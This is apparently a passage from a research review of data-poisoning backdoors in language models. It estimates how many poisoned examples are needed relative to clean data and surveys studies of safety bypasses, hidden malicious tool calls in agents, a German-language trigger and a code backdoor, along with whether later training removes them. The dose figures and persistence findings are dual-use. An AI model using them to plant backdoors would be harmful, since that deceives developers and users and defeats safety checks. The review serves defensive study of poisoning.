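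With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the two fractions are 0.3 and 30, and L is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the second fraction falls to 0.015 and L rises to 76%. Solving the formula for n_p gives the dose needed to transmit half of the trait.

| Matching clean examples | Poisoned examples needed for L = 50% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | No dose is enough |
| 2,000 | About 5,600 |
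| 10,000 | About 1,760 |
| 100,000 | About 1,520 |
| Unlimited | 1,500 |

On this account, the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the amount of matching clean data when that data is scarce, but is almost constant when it's plentiful. Going from 10,000 clean examples to 100,000, for instance, barely changes it. This would fit the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found, if their clean data already supplied enough contrast.

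The regression may also explain why the hidden tool-call experiments seem to show the opposite effect. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, Pallakonda and colleagues' agents kept making the malicious call, but most started making it without the trigger too. The test requests were the same kind of software work as the poisoned examples, so a model that had learned to link the malicious behaviour to the task instead of the trigger could misbehave either way. Clarke and colleagues tested on ordinary conversation, which doesn't include the task that would set off the behaviour in such a model.

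The formula is only a rough guide and can't explain why Google's Gemma 3 learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. The optimiser also matters, since the same model never learned the German backdoor when the researchers trained it with plain gradient descent. Clarke and colleagues found the effect in small models with datasets they built themselves, and they did not test pretraining.

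Web-scale poisoning may also behave differently because the poisoned examples would be spread more thinly. At very low poisoning rates, adding clean data began to weaken the German backdoor again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. A few hundred web pages would always fall below that level. Even with ten million tokens in each batch, Souly and colleagues' 13B run would have spread its 250 documents across 26,000 batches.

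Testing a suspicious fine-tuning dataset by training a model on it alone can be misleading. With 30,000 examples in total, the German backdoor fired 58.7% of the time when 30% of the data was poisoned, but never when all of it was. A developer who trained a test model on only the poisoned part would have missed the backdoor.

### When later training opposes the behaviour

Clean data has a different effect when it comes after the poison. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, later training on harmless examples nearly removed the safety bypass. Later training can therefore explain why a backdoor fails to last, but not why it took many poisoned examples to install. The hidden tool call required at least 750, even with no clean training afterwards.

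Several cases suggest that training removes a backdoor when it directly opposes the planted behaviour. Preference training nearly eliminated the bypass that Sanderson and colleagues planted with about 90 examples. Training Pythia on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated its language switch. The file-path backdoor survived all of Hu and colleagues' post-training, which contained nothing aimed at the attacker's command.

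Other backdoors faded after training on examples that did not directly contradict them. Harmless examples containing no refusals removed Souly and colleagues' bypass. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut the rate of the malicious command in Zhan and colleagues' agents from 100% to 20% or less, and training Llama to talk like a pirate suppressed an unrelated hostile phrase. But Tran and colleagues' code backdoor survived about 1,500 examples that directly contradicted it.

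The backdoor that lasted came from at least 6,800 poisoned examples, while the bypass that preference training removed came from about 90. The larger dose may be why the backdoor lasted, but the models, behaviours and clean data also differed. No study has planted the same behaviour at several doses and then trained each resulting model on the same opposing data.
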